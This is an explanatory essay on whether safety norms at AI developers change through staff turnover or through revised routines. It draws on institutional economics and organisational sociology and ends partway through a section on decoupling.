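# How safety norms spread within AI developers: replacing staff or revising routines

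## What a safety norm is and the two ways it can change

A safety norm is a shared expectation in an organisation about what people must or must not do for safety. Members uphold it by approving of colleagues who follow it and disapproving of those who do not. Hazardous industries have such norms, and so do AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them). A norm can grow stronger or weaker because different people join the company, or because the same people adopt different habits and procedures. Researchers who study organisations have long discussed this difference, and Hodgson's *Institutions and Individuals* describes a rivalry between accounts based on "disposition" and accounts based on "situation".

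Social scientists don't agree on a definition of a norm, but the encyclopedia entry *Norms* lists three elements that many definitions share. The first is a rule that prescribes or forbids some behaviour. The second is that people reward those who follow the rule or punish those who break it, whether with money or just with signs of approval and disapproval. The third is that members of the group recognise the rule and feel entitled to enforce it. The rule can be unwritten, like the ones Setman and Kelly (2020) mention about how close to stand to someone in conversation.

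### One norm in two companies

One safety norm is that a launch waits until the safety tests are finished. Suppose a developer has announced that it will release a new model on Tuesday, but the testers need nine more days to find out whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the norm is strong, the company delays the launch, and colleagues disapprove of a manager who proposes going ahead anyway. If the norm is weak, the company releases the model on Tuesday and the testers send in their results later.

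Suppose 100 people in the company have some say in launches, and 40 of them would object to launching early. Over a year, 20 of the other 60 leave. The company replaces them with 20 people from aviation and drug testing, all of whom would object. There are now 60 objectors, though nobody has changed their mind.

A second company also starts with 40 objectors out of 100, but nobody leaves or joins. Instead, management adds a step to the release process that requires the head of testing to sign a form before anyone publishes a model. People grumble, but after a dozen launches, 20 of those who did not care have come to see an unsigned form as a fault in the launch. This brings the number of objectors to 60, as in the first company.

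The first company's norm changed through selection, which is a change in an organisation's norms that comes from who joins and who leaves. Selection needs turnover, the entry and exit of staff through hiring for growth, resignation and dismissal. But if the people who join resemble those who leave, even replacing half the staff won't change the norm. The second company's norm changed through socialisation, meaning that working in the organisation altered its members' dispositions.

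A staff survey would show the same rise, from 40% to 60%, in both places. To tell them apart one has to follow individuals. In a company of constant size, the change in the share of objectors is the sum of two products:

- the fraction of staff who stayed, times the change in the rate of objecting among them;
- the fraction who were replaced, times the joiners' rate of objecting minus the leavers' rate.

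For the first company, the sum is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2, and for the second it is 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0 = 0.2. An analyst who surveys staff once a year can still attribute to hiring a change that happened on the job. A recruit may arrive indifferent and pick up the objection in her first three months, and the analyst will count her among the joiners who object.

If the first company goes back to hiring whoever is available, its norm will weaken as the cautious people leave. At the second, people may gradually stop objecting if the company drops the form that reminds them to.

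### Habits, routines and procedures

A disposition is a person's standing tendency to act in a certain way, whether she brought it to the job or acquired it there. A habit is a disposition acquired by repetition and triggered by a cue. In *What Are Institutions?*, Hodgson (2006) distinguishes having a habit from acting on it. Someone who habitually looks for the signature, for example, still has that habit on a day with no launch.

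A routine is the group counterpart of an individual's habit. Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines*, a web page for researchers, defines routines as "repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent action carried out by multiple actors". The actions in the second company are interdependent because the test report prompts the head of testing to sign, and the signature prompts an engineer to publish. Hodgson (2004), in *The Concept of a Routine*, adds that when one member leaves, the replacement may have to learn the habits that keep the routine going. Unlike the university, he defines a routine as a stored capacity rather than the behaviour itself, since a firm does not lose its routines overnight when its staff go home. This distinction matters because a developer may launch a major model only a few times a year, and a routine can decay between launches without anyone noticing.

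A procedure is a written rule or process, which may or may not match the routine that people follow. In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues treat written procedures as attempts to manage a routine. They describe a line of research that assumed people carry out routines as designed, and cite fieldwork from 1994 that found more variety in how people performed them than earlier research had acknowledged. A company can rewrite a procedure in an afternoon, but that doesn't change a norm. Revising the routine does, and it takes as long as staff need to form new habits.

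### Belief, conduct and written rule

People's beliefs, their behaviour and the written rules can each change while the other two stay the same. Specialists in industrial safety made much the same division when they tried to measure "safety culture", a term that Cooper (2000), in *Towards a Model of Safety Culture*, complained had a "myriad of definitions". His model has three parts, and *Surfacing your safety culture* pairs each with a way to measure it: surveys for people's perceptions, observation for their behaviour, and audits for the management system. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, likewise distinguishes between how people feel about safety, what they do, and the situation in which they work.

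People often break formal rules, as drivers do with speed limits. Hodgson argues that a law people generally ignore is only a proclamation, not a social rule. For it to become a social rule, somebody has to enforce it until compliance is customary and people feel they ought to comply. Organisational sociologists use "decoupling" to mean a lasting gap between an organisation's formal procedures and what its members do.

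A practice can also continue with no belief or reason behind it. Hodgson retells an anecdote about motorised artillery crews in the Second World War who were filmed pausing for three seconds before each shot. The expert studying the film could not explain the pause, but an old soldier recognised it from the time when horses drew the guns and somebody had to hold the horses before the noise.

The hardest case to see from outside is when people follow a procedure but disregard its purpose. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI companies could learn from earlier disasters, gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran an internal stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions. An auditor with a checklist would still have found that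 the bank had done its stress test. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

### Safety teams, safety frameworks and system cards

A safety team at an AI developer works out what a model could do wrong and tries to reduce the danger. Some teams test models for dangerous capabilities before release, while others research how to keep models under control. A developer can have a safety team without giving it much authority. Kroll and colleagues list safety review without veto power as one way commercial incentives show up in AI companies.

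A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Companies give these policies different names, such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored. The scores were low partly because most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who has the final decision.

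A system card, or model card, is the safety report that a developer publishes with a particular model. It describes the tests that staff ran on that model at the time and what they found. The framework is a promise about all future models, so outsiders can compare it with a card to check roughly whether the developer is following it. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

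The check is rough because both documents come from the company. A developer with careful habits and a thin framework will score worse than a careless one with a thorough framework, and Stelling and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits.

### Why the answer matters

If a company's safety norms depend mostly on who works there, it can best strengthen them by spending its limited money and attention on recruiting and keeping cautious people and choosing carefully whom to promote. If the norms depend mostly on routines, it can hire more or less as before and put the effort into release steps that people will still follow in a hurry.

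Regulators are less free to choose, since a law can require a document or a test much more easily than a temperament. Existing laws regulate procedures. Signatories to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Laws like these will change norms only to the extent that written procedures become routines. If the people matter more, a regulator might do better to protect employees who raise concerns, so that they are less likely to leave or lose their jobs.

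The distinction matters to an employee who is worried about her company and deciding whether to stay. Safety staff have left several developers, some in public protest. On the selection view, each departure weakens the norm a little, so staying has value even for someone who wins few arguments. On the routine view, what she leaves behind matters more, and a test that colleagues still run by habit after she has gone may be worth more than another year of her objections.

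### Whether each mechanism needs the other

Both views may be too simple. Hodgson calls an institution "agent sensitive" if changing the dispositions of some of its members could significantly alter its prevailing conventions, and "agent insensitive" if it would run much the same whoever its members were. His example of an insensitive institution is a market experiment in which computer traders of "zero intelligence" produced results close to those of human traders, because budget limits left them few alternatives. He regards such hard constraints as a special case. People's personalities matter again when they can break a rule and bear the penalty.

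Release processes at an AI developer could fall anywhere along this range. Software that blocks a model's release until someone uploads the test results is close to a hard constraint, though an engineer with the right permissions can switch it off. A policy that lets a senior manager waive the tests "where appropriate" depends almost entirely on the manager. So even within one company, the balance between hiring and procedure probably varies with how much discretion each procedure leaves.

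Some evidence suggests that neither the right people nor the right procedures are enough on their own. One popular procedure is to appoint a critic to attack the safety case for a product. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments on team discussion in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was insincere or the others saw it as a formality. Hiring real sceptics might avoid this problem, but the same paper argues that a sincere critic also achieves little without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision, all of which the organisation has to provide. It adds that even a culture that lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one works only if the organisation has decided beforehand to accept the short-term loss.

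Each mechanism can also cause the other. A strict sign-off step may drive out people who cannot stand waiting, so that a change of routine causes selection. Cautious recruits may also introduce such a step themselves. The sum for the two companies above would not show either effect separately.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers have studied the question in several ways. Some use formal models to calculate what should happen to a norm at given rates of hiring, leaving and learning. Laboratory experimenters replace the members of small groups one at a time and watch whether the group's norm survives. This isolates the mechanism, but in a setting with little at stake. Statistical field studies follow people who move between workplaces and measure how much of their conduct moves with them. Case studies of factories, spaceflight, hospitals and government cover real hazards and real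 pressure, but staff and procedures usually change at the same time. For AI developers, the evidence is the public record up to late 2026: departures, appointments, successive versions of safety frameworks, system cards and accounts of incidents.

No published study seems to have compared the two mechanisms inside an AI developer. Doing so would require questioning the same employees repeatedly, observing how they handle actual launches, and knowing the date of every change in staff and procedure. Only the companies could grant that access, and they have confidentiality and reputational reasons to refuse. There are also few such companies, and they grow so fast that new people and new procedures tend to arrive together. Auditors might eventually collect part of the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, recommends that auditors assess whether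 a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident, as well as whether it has safety policies. But a single audit would show only what the norm was at the time. To learn what had changed it, the auditors would have to return and question the same people, including those who had since left.

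## Institutional economics on habits, rules and routines

At the imaginary company that added a sign-off form to its release process, 20 people who had not cared about safety tests came to object to unsigned launches. Mainstream economists have trouble explaining this change. In 1977 the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that researchers should treat people's tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. On their view, the form made it harder to launch early, but the 20 people still want what they wanted before. Institutional economists, whose school began in the United States around 1900, think that the rules people live under can change what they want. Hodgson (2003) defends this view against Stigler and Becker in *The Hidden Persuaders*.

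### How a rule changes what people want

Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), an early member of the school, wrote that circumstances shape institutions "by acting upon men's habitual view of things". In one of his examples, people first want money for what it buys, but come to want it for its own sake in a society where everyone handles and counts it daily.

John Commons used the term "going concern" for a firm, a trade union or any other group that keeps running while its members change. Its "working rules" set out what members may, must and cannot do, and the group enforces them. Commons also thought that people seldom notice the force of a custom until it changes. An engineer who has always waited for the testers before launching a model may see this as just how launches are done, and recognize it as a rule only when a new manager stops waiting.

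Hodgson tries to explain how rules change the people who follow them. A rule, with its incentives and penalties, makes people act in a certain way, and repetition turns that behavior into a habit. The habit affects their preferences and beliefs, partly because people find reasons for what they already feel inclined to do. When most of a group has the habit and could put it into words, its members may come to regard it as the right way to behave and expect it of others, which strengthens the original rule.

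His standard example is a commuter who takes the bus because it is cheap and pollutes less. When the bus company withdraws the service, she starts driving. At first she still prefers buses, but after driving for long enough she may stop preferring them, even though nobody has argued with her or given her new information about buses.

A person can obey a rule without being changed in this way. Hodgson contrasts the commuter with a driver who slows down on seeing a police car. The driver wants to avoid a fine both before and after he sees the police, so his unchanged preferences explain why he slows down. The engineers at the company with the form probably begin like this driver, looking for the signature because publishing without it would get them into trouble. On Hodgson's account, the norm has changed only when an unsigned form looks wrong to them even if no one would find out.

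Dropping the form should reveal the difference. If the engineers' tastes never changed, they should go back to early launches as soon as the penalty disappears. Hodgson (2004), in *Reclaiming Habit for Institutional Economics*, argues that habits last longer, so people go on thinking and acting in the old way after the constraint has gone. But even if the engineers still waited for a signature, that would not settle the dispute with Stigler and Becker. Hodgson accepts the economist Lawrence Boland's argument that no observation can refute the claim that people maximise something, because a defender can always add another thing that they might be maximising. An engineer who still waits may, for instance, be protecting her reputation. Hodgson therefore rests his case on which theory explains more, and complains that Stigler and Becker assume tastes without explaining where they come from.

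His own account is incomplete too, because he does not say how many repetitions a habit needs. This matters here because the commuter drives about 400 times a year, while a developer may launch a major model three or four times. If habits need frequent practice, they should form more readily around daily work, such as reviewing code or limiting access to a model, than around the launch decision itself.

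### "Downward causation" and why Hodgson dropped the term

Hodgson called this process "reconstitutive downward causation". "Downward" means from the institution to the individual, and "reconstitutive" means that the individual's dispositions change as well as her options. He took "downward causation" from psychology, where Roger Sperry had used it, and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, a system changes the make-up of a population by favouring some members over others, without changing any of them, as when a company selects its staff. In the strong form, the members themselves change, as when a company socialises its staff.

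Both mechanisms occur in a computer simulation that Hodgson built with the economist Thorbjørn Knudsen, in which cars must settle on driving on the left or the right. Selection shifts the population towards the emerging convention, and the surviving cars also develop a habit of keeping to one side. Hodgson reports that habit played a vital part alongside deliberation and selection, and that a settled convention could withstand a good deal of erratic driving. This is weak evidence about real organisations, because Hodgson and Knudsen programmed the cars to be able to form habits. The simulation does show that the two mechanisms can operate together.

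Hodgson later decided that "causation" was the wrong word. In a 2011 note, *Downward Causation*, he credits the doubt first to Achim Stephan, a philosopher friend, and then to two published critiques. One of these, by Carl Craver and William Bechtel, holds that causes operate only between things at the same level. A company is made up of its staff and their relations to each other, so it can't act on them from outside. Hodgson now writes of "reconstitutive downward effects", which occur when a system creates or repeats conditions that can be related to changes in the character of its parts.

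He has kept the rest of the argument, and the correction is useful in practice because it points researchers to acts they can look for. To explain how "the culture made her cautious", a researcher has to identify what people did, such as refusing to publish without a signature or raising an eyebrow at a colleague who suggested doing so.

### The objection from reflection

The British sociologist Margaret Archer thinks instead that social circumstances affect people through an "internal conversation", in which people consider what they care about, what their situation allows, and what to do. A rule can obstruct or help only a project that somebody already has. For example, a sign-off form constrains an engineer who wants to launch on Tuesday, but she can comply, look for a way round it, or join others in trying to abolish it.

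Fleetwood (2007), in *Structure, Institution, Agency, Habit and Reflexive Deliberation*, compares Archer with Hodgson and finds that habit alone cannot explain how people act. A commuter might notice one morning that driving has become a bad habit, remember her worries about pollution, and buy a bicycle. A driver can follow his usual route without thinking until he meets a traffic jam, but then he has no habit for choosing which way to turn.

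Hodgson replies that reflection itself depends on habits of language and classification that a person acquired earlier, without which she could not make sense of her situation. He also accepts that people deliberate when their habits conflict or are inadequate for a complex situation, and he denies that institutions entirely determine anyone's aims.

Fleetwood answers by separating several meanings of the claim that habit comes first. Habit may well have evolved before deliberation, and the brain may need habits in order to deliberate. But it doesn't follow that habit is decisive in a particular choice, which is usually what social scientists want to know. Fleetwood leaves open a dispute between Hodgson and Archer over what causes deliberation. Hodgson rejects uncaused causes, so he thinks deliberation must have a cause. Archer answers that having a private mind in which to weigh things up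 is part of being human, but Hodgson would not accept that as a cause.

Fleetwood also thinks Archer underrates habit when she writes that habitual action soon becomes obsolete in a fast-changing society. He points to Angie, one of Archer's interviewees, who considered nursing and then became a secretary like her mother and aunt. Angie deliberated, but she almost certainly never considered welding, because her own and other people's habits had already determined which jobs she would think about.

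Both sides of this exchange matter for AI developers. A new model may have a dangerous ability that no existing test covers, which puts staff in the position of the driver in the traffic jam. What they do will then depend more on what they care about and how well they think, which favours careful hiring. But habit may determine whether anyone thinks to look for the ability. Archer's account also allows that an engineer could sign forms for ten years and still think they are only for show.

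### Routines as memory and as truce

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter moved the argument from individuals to firms. They compared a firm's routines to genes because routines last and carry information about how to do things. Much of a firm's knowledge isn't written in a manual or held by any one person. Staff remember how to do things, such as launching a product, largely by doing them.

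Hodgson explains how this works with an experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan, which linked routines to procedural memory, the kind people use to ride a bicycle. In a routine, one person's action prompts the next person's, so each member needs to remember only her own part and the cue for it. Such knowledge decays slowly, but it is hard to put into words or apply in new circumstances. A testing team that loses one member can usually teach a successor, because the others still supply the cues. If the whole team resigns in a week, its successors may have only the written protocol to learn from.

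Nelson and Winter also described routine operation as a "truce" between people whose interests conflict. Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter (2005) explain in *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* that members of an organisation have to be able to predict one another's behaviour in order to coordinate. They can predict it while conflict takes familiar forms, but hardly when it keeps taking new ones. Suppose a developer's product managers want three days of safety testing and the testers want three weeks. After some bad-tempered launches they settle on nine days, which neither side thinks is right but both can plan around.

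A truce makes the routine hard to revise, because any proposal to change it invites everyone to reopen the bargain. If the testers ask for two more days, the product managers may ask why the testers have a veto at all. The renewed quarrel, and the period in which nobody knows what the others will do, then disrupt work more than the two extra days would. This makes a good safety routine harder for a manager to trim and a poor one harder to improve.

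According to Becker and colleagues, managers can still choose a model practice to copy, press staff to adopt it and stop some existing practices, but they rarely control the details. Nelson and Winter thought that routine operation was consistent with "laxity, slippage, rule-breaking, defiance, and even sabotage". Staff also alter routines as they perform them, sometimes without instruction from managers.

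Becker and colleagues collect evidence from ordinary industry. When a small food company adopted ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management, writing down its practices disrupted how employees were used to working together, and some resisted. Employees had to trust management before they would carry out the changes. Comparative research found that the same standard reproduced existing hierarchies in French companies but reinforced the autonomy of skilled workers in German ones. Identical written procedures therefore led to different routines, depending on how each company already worked. None of these firms faced a catastrophic hazard, and a frightening accident might make employees more willing to give up an old truce.

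### How routines outlast their members

Habits pass between people only indirectly. In Hodgson's account, a newcomer copies her colleagues, or acts as they do because the rules leave her little choice, and then forms a similar habit. She may copy the action without learning the reason for it, like the artillery crews who still paused for horses after the horses were gone.

Copying a routine from one organisation to another is harder than copying a habit from one person to another. People's ability to imitate evolved over millions of years, whereas organisations are recent and often bad at telling which parts of a practice matter. Hodgson finds that successful transfers typically combine written instructions with personal contact and example, often through consultants or employees who change jobs. The receiving organisation must also be flexible enough to fit the new routine to its own habits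 and beliefs.

Hodgson and Knudsen borrow two terms from the philosophy of biology. Habits and routines are "replicators", things that get copied, and the firm is an "interactor", a cohesive whole whose dealings with its surroundings determine which replicators spread. A routine can survive changes in membership as long as enough trained people remain to prompt and correct newcomers, but it often disappears when its firm does. Hodgson calls the approach an early one with many conceptual problems unsolved, and it gives no figure for how many trained people are enough.

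Michael Hannan and John Freeman, two organisational sociologists, doubt that firms revise their routines much. They think the mix of routines in an industry changes mainly because some firms survive and others fail. If they are right, this process is unlikely to do much for AI safety. There are only a handful of leading developers, so few fail, and customers and investors may reward speed more reliably than caution, in which case a developer with careful routines could be the one to fail.

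### Sorting, shared experience and success

Other economists start from who joins. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, defines culture as shared beliefs and values and derives it from three processes: employers screen applicants, applicants choose employers, and staff learn together under a manager's direction. For example, a head of testing may believe that slow, thorough tests catch real dangers. If she has two equally able candidates and must let whoever she hires make decisions alone, she will prefer the one who shares her belief, because she expects the other to decide wrongly. Applicants prefer a manager who shares their beliefs for the same reason. Once hired, the staff run the experiments she chooses and see the same results, which brings their beliefs closer still.

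Van den Steen's theory contains both selection and socialisation. He concludes that the employees who matter most to a firm will agree with one another most closely. He expects more agreement in older, more successful firms if their managers hold strong convictions and their staff make important decisions. He also finds that culture can persist despite turnover. A norm that survives a change of staff is therefore not enough to show that routines preserved it, because a manager who keeps hiring people like those who left would produce the same result.

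An earlier working paper, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, treats culture as a possible side effect of decisions that people make for other reasons, and concludes that a firm can have too much of it. For example, a developer that hires only people who worry about biological weapons might be slow to notice a different danger. Van den Steen also warns that where culture and performance appear linked, performance may be the cause. A developer's clean record may be the reason its staff share a strong belief in its safety methods.

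An organisation's norms can differ from its members' beliefs even when people sort perfectly by belief. In the draft paper *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) analyse why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs and values, and find such norms more likely in attractive organisations. The leading AI developers seem to fit this description, given their high pay and prestige. The staff of such a company could all be cautious and still frown on anyone who delays a launch, because each wants to remain in good standing with the rest.

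Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson also consider who prospers after joining. Their 2017 draft, *Organizational Dynamics*, represents culture as the share of managers who adopt one of two types. The types differ in how they choose projects and in how far they take other managers' interests into account. A type spreads when the managers who hold it do better. The published version (Besley and Persson, 2024) is framed in terms of social identities and examines the effects of tribalism and charismatic leaders. In that version, a strong culture can be an advantage because it allows top management to delegate more.

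In a textbook equation for growth of this kind, the share of cautious managers, *p*, changes each year by *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*, where *d* is their advantage in pay and promotion over other managers. If the share starts at 40% and *d* is 0.5, it rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, to 52%. If the company instead promotes people who ship early, so that *d* is −0.5, the share falls from 40% to 28%.

The equation gives the same result whether incautious managers leave or become cautious. Another 2017 draft, Besley and Persson's *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, describes the process as socialisation and uses it to explain why dysfunctional cultures arise and resist change. At an AI developer, the process could as easily be selection, if cautious managers leave because they see others win the promotions.

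### What each theory implies for an AI developer

None of these writers had AI developers in mind. The table applies their arguments to a developer that replaces many of its staff but keeps its routines, and to one that keeps its staff but revises its routines.

| Theory | New staff, old routines | Old staff, new routines |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgson on habit | Newcomers acquire the old habits, and in time the old norm | People comply first and come to approve later, if they repeat the new routine often enough |
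| Archer on reflection | Newcomers with other concerns use, bend or challenge the same rules | Each person judges the new routine, and some comply for years without approving |
| Nelson and Winter on routines | Conduct continues if enough experienced people remain and newcomers accept the truce | Old conflicts reopen, and practice may settle some way from the written procedure |
| Van den Steen on shared beliefs | Beliefs shift if the newcomers think differently, but not if managers hire people like those who left | Beliefs shift only if the new routine changes what staff experience together, or whom the company attracts |
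| Besley and Persson on relative success | Any shift fades unless the newcomers' type does at least as well as the old one | Culture shifts if the new routine changes which managers do well |

The theories differ most over a recruit who arrives with no patience for safety tests. If Hodgson is right, a year of working by the routine should make her more patient. Archer would expect the routine's effect to depend on what she thinks of the tests. In Van den Steen's theory, a cautious manager would probably not have hired her. Besley and Persson would look at whether impatient people get promoted.

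The speed of turnover matters more in some of these theories than in others. A company of 100 that replaces 60 people over six years has at least 90 experienced staff each year to show ten newcomers how things work. If it replaces all 60 in one summer, 40 people have to teach 60, and everyone who knew some of the routines may have left. Hodgson, Nelson and Winter would expect the norm to be much more likely to disappear in the second case. In Van den Steen's sorting process, who chooses the 60 matters more than how fast they arrive.

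## Organisational sociology on recruitment, exit and formal rules

In Van den Steen's theory, a manager hires people who share her beliefs because she has to let them make decisions alone. The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider had already argued more broadly, in "The People Make the Place" (1987), that "the attributes of people ... are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung, *The People Make the Place Complicated*, 2008). Many sociologists begin instead with the positions, rules and outside pressures that stay in place while people come and go.

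### How members come to resemble one another

Schneider's model is a cycle that begins with the founder, whose goals and personality shape the organisation and its first hires. Then people apply where they think they would fit in (attraction), the organisation hires applicants who resemble its members (selection), and those who fit badly leave (attrition). Each round narrows the range of people in the organisation. Schneider used "selection" only for hiring, but the whole cycle, including departures, is selection in the broader sense.

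Schneider thought that structures and procedures also grow out of an organisation's people, so a manager who rewrites the procedures but keeps the staff should expect little change in conduct. At a developer known for caution, cautious people would apply, interviewers would favour them, and impatient employees would leave for rivals. The same cycle would make a developer known for speed less cautious. Like Van den Steen, Schneider thought that an organisation's members could become too similar.

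The evidence for the cycle is better on attrition than on attraction. Charles O'Reilly, Jennifer Chatman and David Caldwell (1991) found that employees whose values matched their employer's were more satisfied and less likely to leave, which supports attrition. *Do People Make the Place* tested attraction among people who had job offers from two organisations and accepted one. On Schneider's account, the people who chose one organisation should have had different personalities from those who chose the other, but of the needs measured, the two groups differed only in their need for achievement. These traits are very general, though, and two people with the same need for achievement can disagree completely about whether a model is safe to release.

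### When the objectors leave first

Attrition weakens a safety norm fastest if the people who would object to a breach leave first. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 staff would object to an early launch. The company launches early anyway, and 20 of the objectors resign while everyone else stays. It hires 20 replacements from a pool in which 40% would object, which adds eight objectors and brings the total to 28. The norm is now weaker even though the company recruited as it always had. To get back to 40, it would have had to hire only objectors.

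The remaining staff agree more, and each objector risks more by dissenting. In a launch meeting of six people drawn at random, the chance that an objector has no ally rises from about 8% to about 20%. Colleagues can more easily dismiss a lone objector as eccentric, and she takes all the blame for the delay. If she then falls silent or resigns, the next objector is even less likely to find support.

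This spiral depends on the objectors leaving first. Staff also resign for better offers, and the people with the best offers may care about safety no more than their colleagues do. A company that delays its launches may lose its impatient staff instead.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) analyses a dissatisfied member's choice between leaving, which he called exit, and staying to complain, which he called voice. His starting point was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly despite competition from lorries for freight. Hirschman suspected that the lorries had made things worse, because the customers who would have complained loudest switched to the road, while the railway could fall back on public money and was little affected by losing them. A developer that can replace a departing safety researcher within weeks is in much the same position, because it loses a critic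 with little disruption.

The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave. In Hirschman's analysis, loyalty keeps people in place long enough to try voice. But a manager can safely ignore an employee she knows will never resign.

Hirschman applied the argument to officials who opposed the Vietnam War and stayed in the Johnson administration. He drew on James Thomson, a former official who described how colleagues gave the doubters a recognised role as dissenters. Everyone heard them out, but their objections made little difference because everyone knew in advance what they would say. The doubters told themselves that policy would be even worse without them. An employee who stays at an AI developer to argue for caution could deceive herself in the same way.

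Hirschman also noticed that nobody can entirely leave an organisation whose products affect everyone. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and a researcher who resigns from an AI developer is still affected by its models. The researcher therefore has a reason to keep caring what the company does, and perhaps to resign in public, which combines exit with voice. A public resignation might alert regulators or put off applicants, but it still leaves one fewer objector inside the company.

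### Founding conditions and resistance to change

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in "Social Structure and Organizations" (1965) that organisations keep features from the period when their type first appeared, because founders build with the techniques, laws and labour available at the time. He compared American industries and found that those formed before the factory age still relied more on self-employed people and family labour in the mid-twentieth century.

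He gave several possible reasons why an old form persists. It may still be the best way to do the work, people with a stake in it may be defending it, or the organisation may face no competitor good enough to drive it out. An early safety practice at an AI developer might last for any of these reasons, so its age is poor evidence that it works.

A lasting mark is also not evidence for structure over people, since founders may have hired people like themselves, as Van den Steen's managers do. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need a company whose founding generation had left and whose later recruits came from somewhere quite different. If the practice survived there, Schneider's cycle could hardly be the cause.

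In "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (1984), Hannan and Freeman explained why they expect industries to change mainly as firms replace one another. They argued that customers, investors and regulators want an organisation to deliver the same quality every time and to be able to explain what it did. An organisation can do this only if it reproduces its structure from one day to the next, and a structure that reproduces itself reliably is hard to alter. The organisations that survive therefore tend to be the ones that resist change.

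Hannan and Freeman distinguished an organisation's periphery from its core, which consists of its mission, forms of authority, basic technology and strategy for reaching customers. Changing any part of the core makes an old organisation somewhat like a new one, with unfamiliar roles and untested relationships, and for a while it is more likely to fail. They argued that organisations do change, but usually too slowly to keep up with their surroundings.

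The distinction between core and peripheral features suggests that some safety measures at AI developers will last much longer than others. A company can set up a safety team quickly and disband it even faster, because the team is peripheral. Giving the head of testing a veto over launches changes who has authority, and authority is part of the core. Managers will probably resist such a veto, but once it is established, their successors should find it hard to remove.

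However, Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to grow with age, and most developers are young. A company that doubles its staff in a year and reorganises every few months may not yet have much structure to reproduce. Their theory implies that its safety practices should be easier both to improve and to lose than those of an old chemical firm.

### Routines that change and rules that stay

By contrast, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland argued in 2003 that a routine can change from within, without an order from management or a change of staff. They distinguished the "ostensive" aspect of a routine, people's general idea of it, from its "performative" aspect, what particular people do on a given day. People use the idea to guide what they do and explain it to others. But each performance differs a little from the last, and the differences can alter the idea.

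*Ever-Changing Routines* (Geiger and Schröder, 2014) describes Feldman's study of five routines in student housing administration, all of which changed markedly from year to year. The administrators were usually dissatisfied with how things had gone and did them differently the next year. Pentland and two colleagues later studied invoice processing and found that staff handled no two invoices in the same way.

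Safety testing at an AI developer could weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Suppose that in March the testers run every test and write a report, and the company waits for the report before launching. In July the testers are short of time, so they send partial results each evening, which the product managers find very convenient. By November everyone thinks of testing as the activity that produces the evening results, and the company launches before the final report is ready. The same process could equally strengthen a norm if the evening results revealed a problem and staff began to insist on seeing them.

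Geiger and Schröder object that this view gives individuals too much power over routines. If every performance can remake the routine, it is hard to see why organisations so often stay the same despite their members' efforts to change them. In their example, a close observer would see small differences in how someone brushes their teeth from one morning to the next, but it is doubtful that these could ever add up to a radical change. They also object that Feldman, Pentland and their followers put rules in the same category as tools, even though people can be punished for breaking a rule, while a tool such as a hammer only limits what they can do.

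In Geiger and Schröder's account, routines rest on rules. Like a norm, a rule expresses an expectation that others can enforce. It remains in force when somebody breaks it. It is also fairly abstract, so people have to interpret it before they can apply it to a case. A routine consists of these rules, people's interpretation of them, and people's observable actions.

A company's response to a breach reveals more about its safety norms than the breach itself. Suppose a manager releases a model with nine days of testing left. The company may reprimand him and keep the rule, in which case the breach has probably strengthened the norm. It may question whether the rule was sensible and rewrite it, which the organisational theorist Chris Argyris called double-loop learning. Or it may do nothing, so that other managers follow his example and the routine drifts. An outsider who knows only that a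 developer skipped a test cannot tell which of these is happening.

Sidney Winter pointed out that some organisations have routines for revising their routines. A yearly review of a safety framework is one example. It lets a company correct a bad rule openly, but it also makes relaxing a good rule look more respectable.

Neither side's evidence settles how routines behave under serious hazard. Feldman's administrators could amend their procedures every year without much risk, and Geiger and Schröder offer a conceptual argument with no measurements of their own. Their account also depends on people, because a rule can survive a breach only if someone is willing to impose the sanction. If the staff who used to do so have resigned, the rule can lose its force even if its wording stays the same.

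### Procedures for an outside audience

Sometimes nobody expects a rule to guide the work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), which made decoupling a central idea in the study of organisations. They argued that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. A hospital, school or bank without them would have trouble finding money, staff and public trust.

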